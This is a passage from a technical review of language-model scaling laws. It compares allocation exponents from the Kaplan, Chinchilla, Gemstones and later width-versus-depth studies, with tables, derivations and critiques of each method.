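The exponent rises before it falls because a given percentage increase in the layers' parameters raises the total parameter count more once embeddings no longer dominate it. Making the model larger then reduces loss more than it did at smaller sizes, so the optimal N grows faster with compute.

To imitate the 2020 study, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones. The formula that generated the curves has a true exponent in total parameters of 0.51 with the corrected constants and 0.46 with the original ones. Counting only non-embedding parameters and using this range of sizes were therefore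 enough to produce an exponent close to the 2020 study's 0.73.

The same approach explains much of the disagreement about loss and compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a loss exponent of 0.057 before correcting for batch size, while the 2022 formula implies 0.155 to 0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to their artificial curves, they got 0.066 to 0.069. The missing floor is an important part of the gap. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov fitted loss against size for six Pythia models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half.

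### Small experiments that support the counting argument

Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on a collection of books. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

They then compared ways of setting the learning rate, counting all parameters each time:

| Learning rate | Runs per model | Exponent |
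|---|---|---|
| Same for all models, no decay | One | 0.58 |
| Best for each model, no decay | One | 0.49 |
| Best for each model, cosine decay | One | 0.46 |
| Best for each model, cosine decay | Six, of different lengths | 0.49 |

The last two rows correspond roughly to the 2020 and 2022 methods. By Hoffmann's explanation, moving from the 2020 method to the 2022 method should lower the exponent, but here it rose slightly. Tuning the learning rate had a larger effect, as it did for Porian and colleagues. These models are very small and have a context of only 16 tokens, so differences of 0.03 may mean little.

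Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponents depend on whether embedding parameters are counted, using transformers with two layers and a context of 100 tokens. The best model size grew as the 0.74 power of compute when they excluded embeddings, but parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate when they included them. The effect appeared without a change to the learning-rate schedule, though they suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper networks. Their fit without embeddings is rough, since its exponents for parameters and tokens add up to 1.13 instead of about 1.

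Another result from Barkeshli and colleagues suggests that the exponent is not always one half. With maximal update parametrization (μP), which Dey's team had used for some of the Cerebras-GPT models, the exponent for networks of two and four layers was about 0.42. At that value, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and these runs also had a shorter context and smaller batches than the runs used for comparison.

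### Where the two accounts disagree

Porian et al. and Pearce and Song agree that the counting method was the largest cause, that the optimizer's settings also matter, and that learning-rate decay has little effect on the exponent. They disagree about how much the counting method explains. In Pearce and Song's calculation, it raises the exponent by about 0.27, which leaves almost none of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to explain. In Porian's runs, correcting the count lowered the exponent by only 0.13 to 0.17, and reaching 0.72 with a tuned optimizer also required the long warmup.

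Porian's team did not report results for the old way of counting with a tuned optimizer and a short warmup, which would have measured the effect of counting alone. Their evidence still applies more directly to the 2020 study than Pearce and Song's, because they used similar model sizes, budgets and training settings to that study. Their budgets were about a thousand times those of Pearce and Song's experiments. Pearce and Song's calculation also assumes that Hoffmann's formula holds for models with fewer than a thousand parameters in their layers, although DeepMind's smallest model had 44 million in total. The calculation leaves out the warmup and the batch size, so it cannot explain the uncorrected exponent of 0.88.

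Pearce and Song add a reason to expect the same error in any study of small models that leaves out embeddings, however carefully the researchers tune the training. They recommend counting all parameters. Porian and colleagues count the output matrix but not the input table, which gives the same total if a model uses one table for both input and output. Otherwise the difference can be large, as in Porian's smallest model, which has 5.2 million parameters by their own count and 10 million in total. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not describe how they counted parameters or compute.

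### The shape of the models in these studies

Porian and colleagues chose widths and depths that kept the aspect ratio between 32 and 64, following Kaplan and colleagues. The ratios of their 16 models range from 32 for the three smallest to about 50 for the two largest. The corrected exponent therefore describes only growth in which width and depth increase almost in proportion. Pearce and Song assumed a fixed ratio in their derivation and justified it with Kaplan's finding that shape has little effect on the loss.

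The corrected 2020 law agrees with the 2022 law, which is good evidence that the two groups were measuring the same thing. This agreement does not test the convention of a fixed width-to-depth ratio, because neither group compared exponents for models scaled up in different ways. If model shape had affected both studies in the same way, none of the corrections in Porian's table would have removed that effect.

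The two-layer networks of Barkeshli and colleagues are a partial exception. Their width rises from 64 to 2,048 at constant depth, so the aspect ratio grows from 32 to 1,024. Parameters and tokens still grow at nearly the same rate when the parameter count includes embeddings. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, embeddings make up at least half of a two-layer network's weights at all these widths, so the result is weak evidence about how to divide a large model's weights between width and depth.

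## 2025: the Gemstones models and fits across many shapes

The corrected laws of Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. agree, but both describe models of nearly one shape. In 2025, McLeish and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Columbia University trained 22 transformers, varying width and depth independently. They called the models the Gemstones because the architecture loosely follows Google's Gemma models. When embeddings are counted, their allocation exponents range from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the fitting method and which checkpoints are included. Much of that range seems to be due to factors other than shape.

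### Models away from the usual line

McLeish and colleagues plotted the widths and depths of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama models up to 405 billion parameters, and the models in earlier scaling studies. Most fell near one line, so comparing them could reveal little about the best width-to-depth ratio.

The Gemstones have 11 different widths, from 256 to 3,072, and 18 different depths, from 3 to 80 layers. Their aspect ratios range from 3.2 to 320. The team aimed for models with about 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. At each of the larger sizes, it wanted one model of ordinary shape, one wide and one deep. The table shows the two largest size groups, with parameter counts calculated from the published architecture.

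| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Parameters in layers | Parameters in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 × 1,280 | 36 | 885 million | 129 million |
| 18 × 1,792 | 100 | 867 million | 180 million |
| 8 × 2,560 | 320 | 786 million | 258 million |
| 50 × 1,536 | 31 | 1.77 billion | 155 million |
| 27 × 2,048 | 76 | 1.70 billion | 206 million |
| 12 × 3,072 | 256 | 1.70 billion | 309 million |

Models in the same group have similar total parameter counts, but the wider ones have more of their parameters in the embeddings. The 8-layer model has 11 percent fewer parameters in its layers than the 36-layer model. Under the Kaplan et al. law for non-embedding parameters, this difference alone would raise its loss by about 0.9 percent.

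Each model trained on 350 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text. The team saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens and released over 4,000 checkpoints. The learning rate stayed constant after a warmup of 80 million tokens, so each checkpoint can be treated as a complete run of that length without learning-rate decay.

#### A learning rate for every shape

A comparison between shapes is fair only if each shape has a suitable learning rate. Otherwise a badly tuned wide model would look like evidence against width. McLeish and colleagues combined an existing rule for width with one for depth:

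learning rate = 5 / (width × √depth)

They tested this on four extreme shapes, in runs of about 4 billion tokens. The best learning rates differed widely, but multiplying each by width × √depth gave a value near 5 in every case.

The rule worked less well in long runs. After 50 billion tokens, some of the widest models had loss spikes and did not recover. The team reran them with initial weights and learning rates calculated as if the networks were deeper. For the 8-layer model, this lowered the learning rate from about 0.0007 to 0.0004. The widest models then reached 350 billion tokens. However, any disadvantage they show may partly reflect the lower learning rate.

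The batch size was about 4.2 million tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters would finish training in about 240 steps. Porian and colleagues had found that a large fixed batch makes small models perform worse and raises the allocation exponent, so the Gemstones exponents probably contain some of the same error.

#### Counting operations

The usual compute formula, 6ND, also fails for extreme shapes. The Gemstones with 80 layers of width 256 and 3 layers of width 768 both have about 104 million parameters. The deep model needs more than twice as many operations per token, according to the counting function that McLeish and colleagues published. It compares queries with keys in 80 layers instead of 3, while over a third of the shallow model's weights are input embeddings, which it only looks up.

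### Replacing Approach 1 with a convex hull

In Approach 1, Hoffmann and colleagues took the run with the lowest loss at each of many closely spaced levels of compute. This works when the models form a single series of increasing size, because each model is then the best for some range of budgets. When width and depth both vary, some models are never the best, and the good ones are too far apart to cover every level. Approach 1 still selects a run at each level, so the fit includes many mediocre checkpoints.

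McLeish and colleagues instead fitted their law to the lower convex hull of the checkpoints on a plot of loss against compute. The hull is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the points, and the fit used only the few checkpoints that touch it.

For example, suppose that three checkpoints used 1, 2 and 3 units of compute and reached losses of 3.00, 2.95 and 2.60 nats. If no other checkpoint used 2 units, Approach 1 would keep the middle one. But the hull would exclude it, because its loss is above the 2.80 nats that a straight line between the other two points gives at 2 units.

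Over the first 100 billion tokens, the hull gave these laws for the best number of parameters N and tokens D, with C in operations:

- N = 0.058 × C^0.499
- D = 6.66 × C^0.481

The two exponents are nearly equal, as in Hoffmann et al. The constants imply about 50 tokens per parameter between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations, well above Chinchilla's 20.

The hull's weakness is that it leaves few points to fit. When McLeish and colleagues used checkpoints every 10 billion tokens instead of every 2 billion, the Approach 1 law changed visibly, while the Approach 3 law hardly changed. They left out Approach 2 because their runs do not group neatly at common compute budgets.

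### Allocation exponents from the two methods

For Approach 3, the team fitted the usual loss formula, with a floor but no term for shape, to all the checkpoints. The table gives the allocation exponents from both methods.

| Checkpoints used | Approach 1, embeddings counted | Approach 3, embeddings counted | Approach 1, not counted | Approach 3, not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 | 0.569 | 0.714 |
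| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| Past 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.967 | 0.735 |
| Halved learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.622 | 0.693 |
| Cooldown to zero | 0.597 | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.710 |

With all main runs and embeddings counted, the two fitting methods give exponents of 0.458 and 0.697 on the same models. That difference of 0.24 is about as large as the 0.22 between the 0.73 of Kaplan et al. and the 0.513 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. For a thousand times the compute, the lower exponent implies 24 times the parameters and the higher one implies 123 times.

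The two methods agreed closely on the Chinchilla data, where Approach 1 gave an exponent of 0.50 and the corrected Approach 3 gave 0.513. Methods that agree on a dense set of similar models may therefore still disagree on a sparse and varied set.

### Where the spread comes from

#### Limits on training length

The highest exponents come from fits to checkpoints past 120 billion tokens. At that point, even the largest Gemstones have trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, more than the optimum of about 50 from the hull fit. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would do better for the same compute, but the sample excludes those shorter runs. The best available model at each compute budget is therefore roughly the largest one that can train on 120 billion tokens. With the token count held at that minimum, the best model size grows in direct proportion to compute, which would give an exponent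 of 1. The Approach 1 fits gave 0.80 and 0.97.

The fit to all main runs is also limited at high compute. Above roughly 10²¹ operations, the best model would have more than 2 billion parameters, but the collection contains none that large, so extra compute can only train the largest models on more tokens. This makes the best model size appear to grow more slowly with compute, and probably explains why the Approach 1 exponent drops from 0.499 to 0.458 when the later checkpoints are included.

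#### Learning rate and cooldown

McLeish and colleagues repeated the runs with half the learning rate, stopping at 100 billion tokens. For Approach 1 with embeddings, the resulting exponent differs by only 0.014 from the one for the main runs up to the same point, and by 0.055 from the one for the main runs in full.

For the cooldown test, they took checkpoints every 10 billion tokens, up to 100 billion, and trained each for another 10 percent of its length while lowering the learning rate to zero. Approach 1 gave 0.597 on these runs, 0.10 more than on the main runs up to 100 billion tokens. Something other than the decay may have caused this increase. The shortest of these runs has 11 billion tokens, or 220 per parameter for a 50-million-parameter model, so the small models again have no runs near their best length. The wider spacing of the checkpoints could also matter.

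In both tests, the exponent from Approach 3 differed by less than 0.03 from the exponent in the matching main runs, with or without embeddings. This fits the finding of Porian and colleagues that decay has little effect on the best division of compute.

#### Embeddings

Leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count raised the exponent by 0.11 with Approach 1, close to the change of 0.13 to 0.17 that Porian's team got from correcting how it counted compute. With Approach 3 the exponent rose by only 0.02, so the choice of parameter count cannot explain why that approach gives about 0.70 for these models.

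Approach 3 also gives weight to every checkpoint, while the hull excludes those from poor shapes and those far beyond the best training length. However, dropping all checkpoints after 100 billion tokens barely changed the Approach 3 exponent, so the length of the longest runs is not the explanation either.

#### A reduced sample

For the most informative test, McLeish and colleagues chose only five Gemstones that resembled models in the Chinchilla study in both size and aspect ratio, and kept checkpoints trained on nearly the same numbers of tokens. They then fitted Approach 3 to this sample and to the five matching Chinchilla models.

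| Models | Full sample | Five matched models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemstones | 0.697 | 0.632 |
| Chinchilla study | 0.513 | 0.612 |

The gap between the two collections shrank from 0.18 to 0.02. This suggests that the choice of models and training lengths produced most of the difference, and that the training text and recipe mattered less. With only five models, though, the close agreement could be partly luck.

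The second row is also a reason not to attribute the spread to shape. The models in the Chinchilla study had fairly similar aspect ratios, yet fitting fewer of them raised the exponent by 0.10, a larger change than the 0.065 drop in the Gemstones exponent. A developer could keep the usual shape and still get a quite different recommendation by fitting a different sample of runs.

### What stayed stable

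McLeish and colleagues refitted both laws 22 times, leaving out a different model each time. Across these refits, the recommended tokens per parameter varied by less than the gap between their law and those of Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al., and it varied less with Approach 1 than with Approach 3. No single Gemstone model therefore determined the result, but removing one model at a time is a mild test, as the effect of restricting the training lengths shows.

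The fits also predicted loss accurately. Approach 3, fitted only to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of 0.63 percent, compared with 0.68 percent when the fit included those models. The test used checkpoints between 250 and 350 billion tokens, and the larger models had only about twice as many parameters as the 1-billion group, so this was a short extrapolation.

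A fit can predict the loss accurately and still be wrong about the allocation exponent and the best model size, because the loss is nearly flat around the best division of compute. At about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, the law fitted to the Gemstones predicts losses between roughly 2.05 and 2.07 nats for training lengths from about a tenth to ten times the recommended number of tokens.

The choice of test text made little difference. The team tested the models that had at least about 500 million parameters on Dolma and three other collections of web text (FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM). The losses differed between collections, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Laws fitted to the losses on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu were close to those fitted on Dolma. All the models were trained on Dolma, so these results don't show the effect of changing the training text.

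Scores on question-answering benchmarks were harder to predict. A curve relating average error to loss, fitted to the smaller models, predicted the average error of the 2-billion group well. Another curve, meant to predict accuracy on three benchmarks from the loss on the correct answers, worked poorly. McLeish and colleagues suspect that the variety of shapes made the points scatter around both curves.

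### Deeper per operation, wider per hour

Most of the points on the hull are deep models when the horizontal axis is the number of operations, and wide models when it is GPU-hours. A developer with a fixed number of operations would therefore choose a deeper model than a developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours would.

Deeper models also scored higher on benchmarks. Among the three models with about a billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 8 layers to 18 and again from 18 to 36, at roughly equal compute. McLeish and colleagues saw similar patterns at 500 million and 2 billion parameters, and on many of the individual benchmarks. Depth may explain only part of the improvement, because the deeper models also have more weights in their layers and the widest ones had lower learning rates.

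Deeper models were not always better, even when efficiency was measured in operations. The team calculated that, after training on 300 billion tokens, three very narrow, deep models had needed 40 to 55 percent more operations than the most efficient models to reach the same loss. By the compute law of Kaplan et al., 55 percent more compute lowers loss by only about 2 percent, which agrees with their finding that shape has a small effect.

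The worst shapes needed 210 to 358 percent more GPU-hours than the most efficient models, or about three to four and a half times as many. This result depends on how the team divided the work among GPUs. They used tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices within each layer among several GPUs, but not pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different GPUs. With tensor parallelism, narrow layers leave little work for each GPU, and deep networks run many such layers in sequence. McLeish and colleagues warn that their training-time findings may not hold for other setups.

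The hardware also affected the results. The team used AMD MI250X GPUs, and system problems kept it from using their full capacity. To get figures for their own hardware without repeating the training, other developers can run each shape for a few steps, measure the time per step, and refit the laws to the published losses with the new times.

### The best aspect ratio in versions 1 and 2

McLeish and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on February 7, 2025, and a substantially revised version on September 16. The revision omits the best aspect ratio that the first version gave for each compute budget.

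In version 1, the team added separate terms for width and depth to the usual loss formula:

loss = E + A / width^α + B / depth^β + F / N^γ + G / D^ζ

The fit had nine constants. The team then predicted the loss for about 100 million combinations of shape and training length, and selected the combination with the lowest loss in each range of compute. The best width-to-depth ratio rose slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute, which partly agrees with an earlier projection by Levine et al. The best number of tokens per parameter fell with compute, which is closer to the advice of Kaplan et al. than to that of Hoffmann et al.

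An appendix to version 1 reports a fit of the same formula, without the term for N, to the same data. The best aspect ratio in this fit fell toward zero as compute grew, implying that the largest models should be extremely deep and narrow. The formula with the N term had predicted the opposite trend.

The algebra suggests why this can happen. If the embeddings are negligible, N is proportional to depth × width². For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when

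αA / (2 × width^α) = βB / depth^β

so the best depth grows as width^(α/β). If α is larger than β, depth grows faster than width and the aspect ratio falls. If α is smaller, it rises. The term for N does not enter this condition, because N is fixed, but including it changes the fitted values of α and β. Width and depth together nearly determine N, so a fit can shift some of the benefit of size from one term to another while predicting almost the same losses. With only 22 shapes, all below about 2 billion parameters, the direction of the trend can depend on the formula.

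Version 1 also tried to isolate depth by fitting a law only to models of width 512, and found that the best model size grew much more slowly with compute. But these models have 11 to 16 layers, and their total parameter counts differ by at most about a fifth. That range is too narrow to give a reliable exponent, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of increasing depth alone.

The revised paper, which McLeish and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, omits both formulas with separate terms for width and depth. It adds the tables of exponents, the leave-one-out fits and the benchmark results. Version 1 advised developers to err on the side of making models too wide, while the revision puts more emphasis on deep models' lower loss at equal compute. Both versions report that wide models trained faster on the team's machines.

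## 2025–2026: separate laws for width and depth

In the first version of the Gemstones paper, McLeish and colleagues gave width and depth separate terms and found that the best aspect ratio rose with compute under one formula and fell under another. Several groups have since proposed separate laws for width and depth, based on theory, on the old Chinchilla runs or on new models, but they disagree about whether the ratio should stay constant as models grow. The answer depends on whether extra width and extra depth reduce the loss at the same rate.

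### When a constant ratio is best

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, assume that a model's limited size adds this amount to its loss:

c_m / width + c_l / depth

The constants c_m and c_l measure how much the loss suffers from too little width and too little depth. The layers hold N ≈ 12 × depth × width² weights, so for a fixed N the depth is N / (12 × width²), and the sum becomes

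c_m / width + 12 × c_l × width² / N

Widening the network shrinks the width term and, by removing layers, enlarges the depth term. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to width is zero, which gives width³ = c_m × N / (24 × c_l). Because width / depth equals 12 × width³ / N, the best ratio is

width / depth = c_m / (2 × c_l)

N cancels out, so the best ratio is the same at every size. The 2 appears because making a network 1 percent wider adds twice as many parameters as making it 1 percent deeper. At this ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. Width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3).

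This works only if both terms have the same exponent. With c_m / width^p and c_l / depth^q, the same steps give

width ∝ N^(q / (p + 2q)) and depth ∝ N^(p / (p + 2q))

and the best ratio changes as N^((q − p) / (p + 2q)). If p is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the depth term shrinks more slowly, so the network needs ever more layers to keep up. The best ratio then falls by a factor of 5.6 for every thousandfold increase in parameters.

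### Why both exponents might be one

Liu and Gore base their argument for width on the observation that a language model represents far more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features have to share directions, which researchers call superposition, so they interfere with each other. In a space of d dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions is about 1/d, so the error from interference is roughly inversely proportional to the width.

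In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose that most layers make similar corrections, each with its own error. Averaging the independent errors of L layers reduces the total error by a factor of √L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar picture, a deep network as a collection of shallower ones, to explain why depth hardly mattered. In Liu and colleagues' account, extra layers do help, but only by averaging out errors.

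To see how real models use their layers, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the vectors of 99.6 percent of tokens by similar small angles. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed there. In deeper Pythia models, each layer turned the vectors less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. There was little sign that simple tokens stopped changing earlier than more complicated ones, which would be expected if each extra layer handled a new level of abstraction.

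Many small, similar steps could also mean the layers approximate a smooth path from input to output. Liu and colleagues tested this with toy networks of 6 to 48 layers that learned to imitate a "teacher" network of 128 layers. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the loss eventually fell as 1/depth³. When each layer had its own random weights, the loss fell as about 1/depth. Successive updates in the real models are only weakly related, which fits the averaging explanation better. But the toy networks had no attention, and the group acknowledges that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

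### Fits to the Chinchilla runs

Both groups fitted their formulas to the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from a plot. The last column of the table shows the result of putting the fitted exponents into the formula for the best ratio.

| Fit | Runs | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Change in best ratio with 1,000 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 203 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.6 times |
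| The same, leaving out two layers | 203 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.4 times |
| Liu and Gore | 235 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1.3 times |

The fits are compatible with a constant ratio but don't establish one. In the first row, moving the depth exponent by one standard error gives an 18 percent fall in the best ratio in one direction and a 2.5-fold rise in the other. The width exponent also depends on which runs the fit leaves out. Liu and colleagues dropped the 40 runs with the highest loss, and Liu and Gore dropped the 10 with the least training data.

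The size of the uncertainty in the depth exponent is in doubt. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the runs, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fifteenth of the standard error in the table. The main estimate of 1.2 is far outside that range. One possible cause is that the fitting program stopped too close to its starting values, as DeepMind's had in Approach 3. The table's larger error is more plausible, because width and depth rise together in the Chinchilla models (depth grows roughly as width^0.67), which makes their effects hard to separate.

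Liu and Gore go further and treat the exponents as fixed: 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training data. They derive the data exponent from how softmax slows learning once a model's predictions become confident. With size and data exponents both 1/3, the allocation exponent is exactly 1/2, and they measure 0.51 from the Chinchilla runs. In their view, text and architecture change only the constants, such as c_m and c_l.

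With the exponents fixed, c_m is 381 ± 8 and c_l is 2.98 ± 0.21 for the Chinchilla runs, which gives a best width-to-depth ratio of 64 ± 6. For the Pythia models, the best ratio is 37 ± 7. These differ by about three standard errors, so either the best ratio varies between families or the formula is incomplete. The Pythia estimate is also fragile because it comes from fitting three constants to six models.

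Other quantities derived from these constants are less certain than they look. For example, the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of a ratio of constants. It is 36 when Liu and Gore fit width and depth separately, but 24 when they fit the same runs using N alone.

### Whether existing shapes are independent evidence

Liu and Gore point out that GPT-3, Pythia and the 2025 Farseer models all have aspect ratios near their estimate of 64. They find this unsurprising, because developers "likely explored aspect ratios during model design". Liu and colleagues, however, write that they do not know whether the GPT-3 and Chinchilla teams compared shapes.

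The teams' own papers suggest that OpenAI chose GPT-3's shapes for efficient use of its hardware, DeepMind relied on rules of thumb, and Pythia's developers largely copied GPT-3. The model families are therefore not independent evidence for the same ratio. Pythia's shapes also differ from the best ratio estimated from its own losses. Five of the six models in that fit have ratios of 80 or more, which is more than twice the estimate of 37.

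Farseer's 404 runs cannot settle the question either. Width is always proportional to depth in them, so, as Liu and Gore acknowledge, they cannot separate c_m from c_l. The runs can test the predicted model-size exponent of 1/3. A free fit gives 0.30 ± 0.01, which is close to the prediction but three standard errors below it. As with nanochat, other pairs of width and depth exponents would fit about as well.

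### The case for growing mainly in width

Fahim and Karim (2026) propose a very different rule in *The Depth Delusion*. They trained 30 transformers with 27 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and concluded that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. They also argue that beyond a critical depth, extra layers raise the loss. They estimate that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep.

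Since N is proportional to depth × width², the two exponents imply that

N ∝ C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34) = C^0.80

This leaves C^0.20 for training tokens. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would use about 250 times the parameters but only four times the text. The parameter exponent of 0.80 is further from the 0.5 of Hoffmann et al. than Kaplan's 0.73 is.

The derivation does not support these values. It sets the penalty for excess depth to zero, so the loss depends on width and depth only through N, and no shape can be better than another. Its final formula also gives about 0.28 for both exponents, not 0.12 and 0.34, with the loss exponents for N and data that the paper takes from Kaplan et al.

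The best shapes in the experiments do not support growing width faster than depth, a claim that could hold even if the growth of N is wrong. Among five models with about 1 billion parameters, the best had 24 layers of width 1,792. Among five with about 3 billion, the best had 40 layers of width 2,432. Depth therefore rose by 67 percent and width by 36 percent, the opposite of the claimed pattern. The 40-layer model also has twice the maximum depth for its width under Fahim and Karim's rule of thumb. At 7 billion parameters they tried only two shapes, which is too few to locate an optimum.

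#### The 32-layer and 64-layer models

At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298 nats, and one with 64 layers of width 2,816 reached 2.417. The deeper model had 7 percent fewer parameters and used 10 percent less training compute. By Kaplan's law for compute, the difference in compute would explain only about 0.01 of the 0.12 nats between them.

Fahim and Karim trained all 30 models with the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, and one random seed. They tested other rates only at 16 layers, where doubling the rate raised the loss by 0.10 nats and cutting it to a third raised it by 0.06. A poor learning rate could therefore produce most of the gap between the two large models.

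The rate may not have favored the shallower one. The Gemstones rule makes the learning rate proportional to 1 / (width × √depth), and width × √depth is the square root of N / 12, so under that rule models with the same N need the same rate whatever their shape. But the rate should fall by a factor of about 2.6 between the 1-billion and 7-billion models. Using one rate for all sizes can therefore distort the trend across sizes that the growth exponents describe.

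A smaller experiment points more directly to a training problem. At width 512, going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468 nats, and 32 layers gave 3.441. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one of the same width can, because its extra layers could leave the vector unchanged. The higher losses therefore mean that training failed to find a solution as good as the 16-layer network's, unless the differences are noise from a single seed.

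Fahim and Karim's own explanation is that gradients shrink exponentially toward the lowest layers, which then cannot learn. They measured the gradients after 1,000 training steps, halfway through the warmup. Small gradients also don't necessarily slow learning, because AdamW rescales them.

The records of the largest runs are inconsistent too. Two tables give different widths and parameter counts for the 64-layer model. According to the paper, training used up to 140 billion tokens, but the logged steps and listed batch size imply about 18 billion for the 7-billion-parameter models.

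### CompleteP: adjusting training to depth

Nolan Dey, first author of the Cerebras-GPT paper, and others introduced CompleteP in *Don't be lazy* (2025) to train deep networks more fairly. The method extends maximal update parametrization (μP) from width to depth.

Depth affects how far a training step moves a network's output, because every layer adds its own output to the same vector. At the start of training the layers' outputs are random, so L of them add up to about √L times the size of one. During training, the changes to the layers' outputs tend to push the prediction in the same direction, so they add up to about L times the size of one change. A learning rate that suits a 16-layer network can therefore move the output of a 64-layer network roughly four times as far in a single step.

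The remedy is to multiply each layer's output by 1 / L^α. With α = 0.5, the sum of the random outputs stays the same size at any depth, so the usual initial weights still work. But the changes during training still add up to √L times one change, so the learning rate must fall as 1 / √L. Each layer of a deep network then stays close to its initial behavior and makes poor use of its nonlinear functions, which researchers call "lazy" learning. CompleteP sets α to 1, which keeps the total change the same size without lowering the learning rate, so every layer can keep learning.

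The table shows the final loss of two networks, each with about 1.5 billion parameters in its layers.

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | μP | α = 0.5 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 1,984 | 62 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 × 832 | 4.6 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 34 percent less compute for the deep network and 12 percent less for the 32-layer network. The ordinary shape was better in every case, but CompleteP reduced the penalty for the extreme shape from 0.084 nats to 0.044. A study that used only μP would therefore have overstated the penalty for depth by nearly a factor of two.

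### Predicted and measured penalties

These results can be used to test the constant-ratio law on shapes outside the range it was derived from. The predictions below use Liu and Gore's constants for the Chinchilla runs. Each row compares an unusual shape with a better or more ordinary one of similar size.

| Source | Layers × width | Compared with | Predicted extra loss | Measured extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
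| Kaplan and colleagues | 6 × 4,288 | 48 × 1,600 | 0.29 | at most 0.07 |
| *Don't be lazy*, CompleteP | 179 × 832 | 32 × 1,984 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Fahim and Karim | 12 × 2,560 | 24 × 1,792 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Fahim and Karim | 80 × 1,024 | 24 × 1,792 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fahim and Karim | 72 × 1,792 | 40 × 2,432 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Fahim and Karim | 64 × 2,816 | 32 × 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The law overstates how much the two most extreme shapes, with aspect ratios of 715 and 4.6, raise the loss by a factor of four. The studies used different texts and vocabularies, so small discrepancies mean little, but these are large. The formula with one term for width and one for depth may describe only shapes near the usual width-to-depth ratio. Liu and Gore present it as an approximation for large models, and six layers may be too few for it to hold.

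Fahim and Karim's deep models are the exception, doing much worse than the law predicts. Their 80-layer model has a less extreme shape than the 179-layer CompleteP network, and both groups trained on SlimPajama, yet the penalty for its shape was more than three times as large. This is the best evidence that training problems, rather than an inherent limit on depth, caused most of the "depth delusion". Fahim and Karim acknowledge that methods for stabilizing deep networks might reduce the effect.

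The constant-ratio law also predicts that the loss changes little near the best ratio. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the loss by less than 5 percent of its reducible part. Their formulas give slightly more, about 7 percent at both ends, or 0.05 nats for a model with a billion parameters. Most model families are within this range, so a slow drift in the best ratio would be hard to detect from their losses.

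### A theory in which the data set the ratio

Liu and Gore's claim that data affect only the constants conflicts with *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025), which solves a simplified transformer mathematically. The network reads input-output pairs from an unknown linear function and must predict the output for a new input. Each layer acts like a step of gradient descent on these examples, so a deeper network can refine its answer more times.

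Whether depth helps depends on the examples. If the inputs have the same pattern of correlations in every context, the network can store a correction for that pattern in its weights, and one layer is enough when the context is long. If the pattern changes at random from one context to the next, a stored correction no longer works and more layers reduce the loss. In that case, the loss due to size has the form

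c_N / width^(νβ) + c_L / depth^β

Here β reflects how difficult the function is to learn, and ν measures how quickly the less important directions in the inputs fade. In the general formula, p is νβ and q is β, so the best depth grows as width^ν. A constant ratio is best only if ν is 1. If ν is 2, depth should grow as the square of width.

Bordelon and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that existing theory "cannot justify" scaling at a fixed width-to-depth ratio "as compute optimal". Liu and Gore have since offered a justification, but its exponents come from different assumptions. The 2020 finding that images favor much deeper networks than text is compatible with both accounts, because it is a comparison between kinds of data and doesn't show how the best ratio changes with model size. The regression theory covers a far simpler task than language and uses attention without the softmax, so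 it shows that the best ratio can change with size, but not that it does in language models.

### Small models that favor depth

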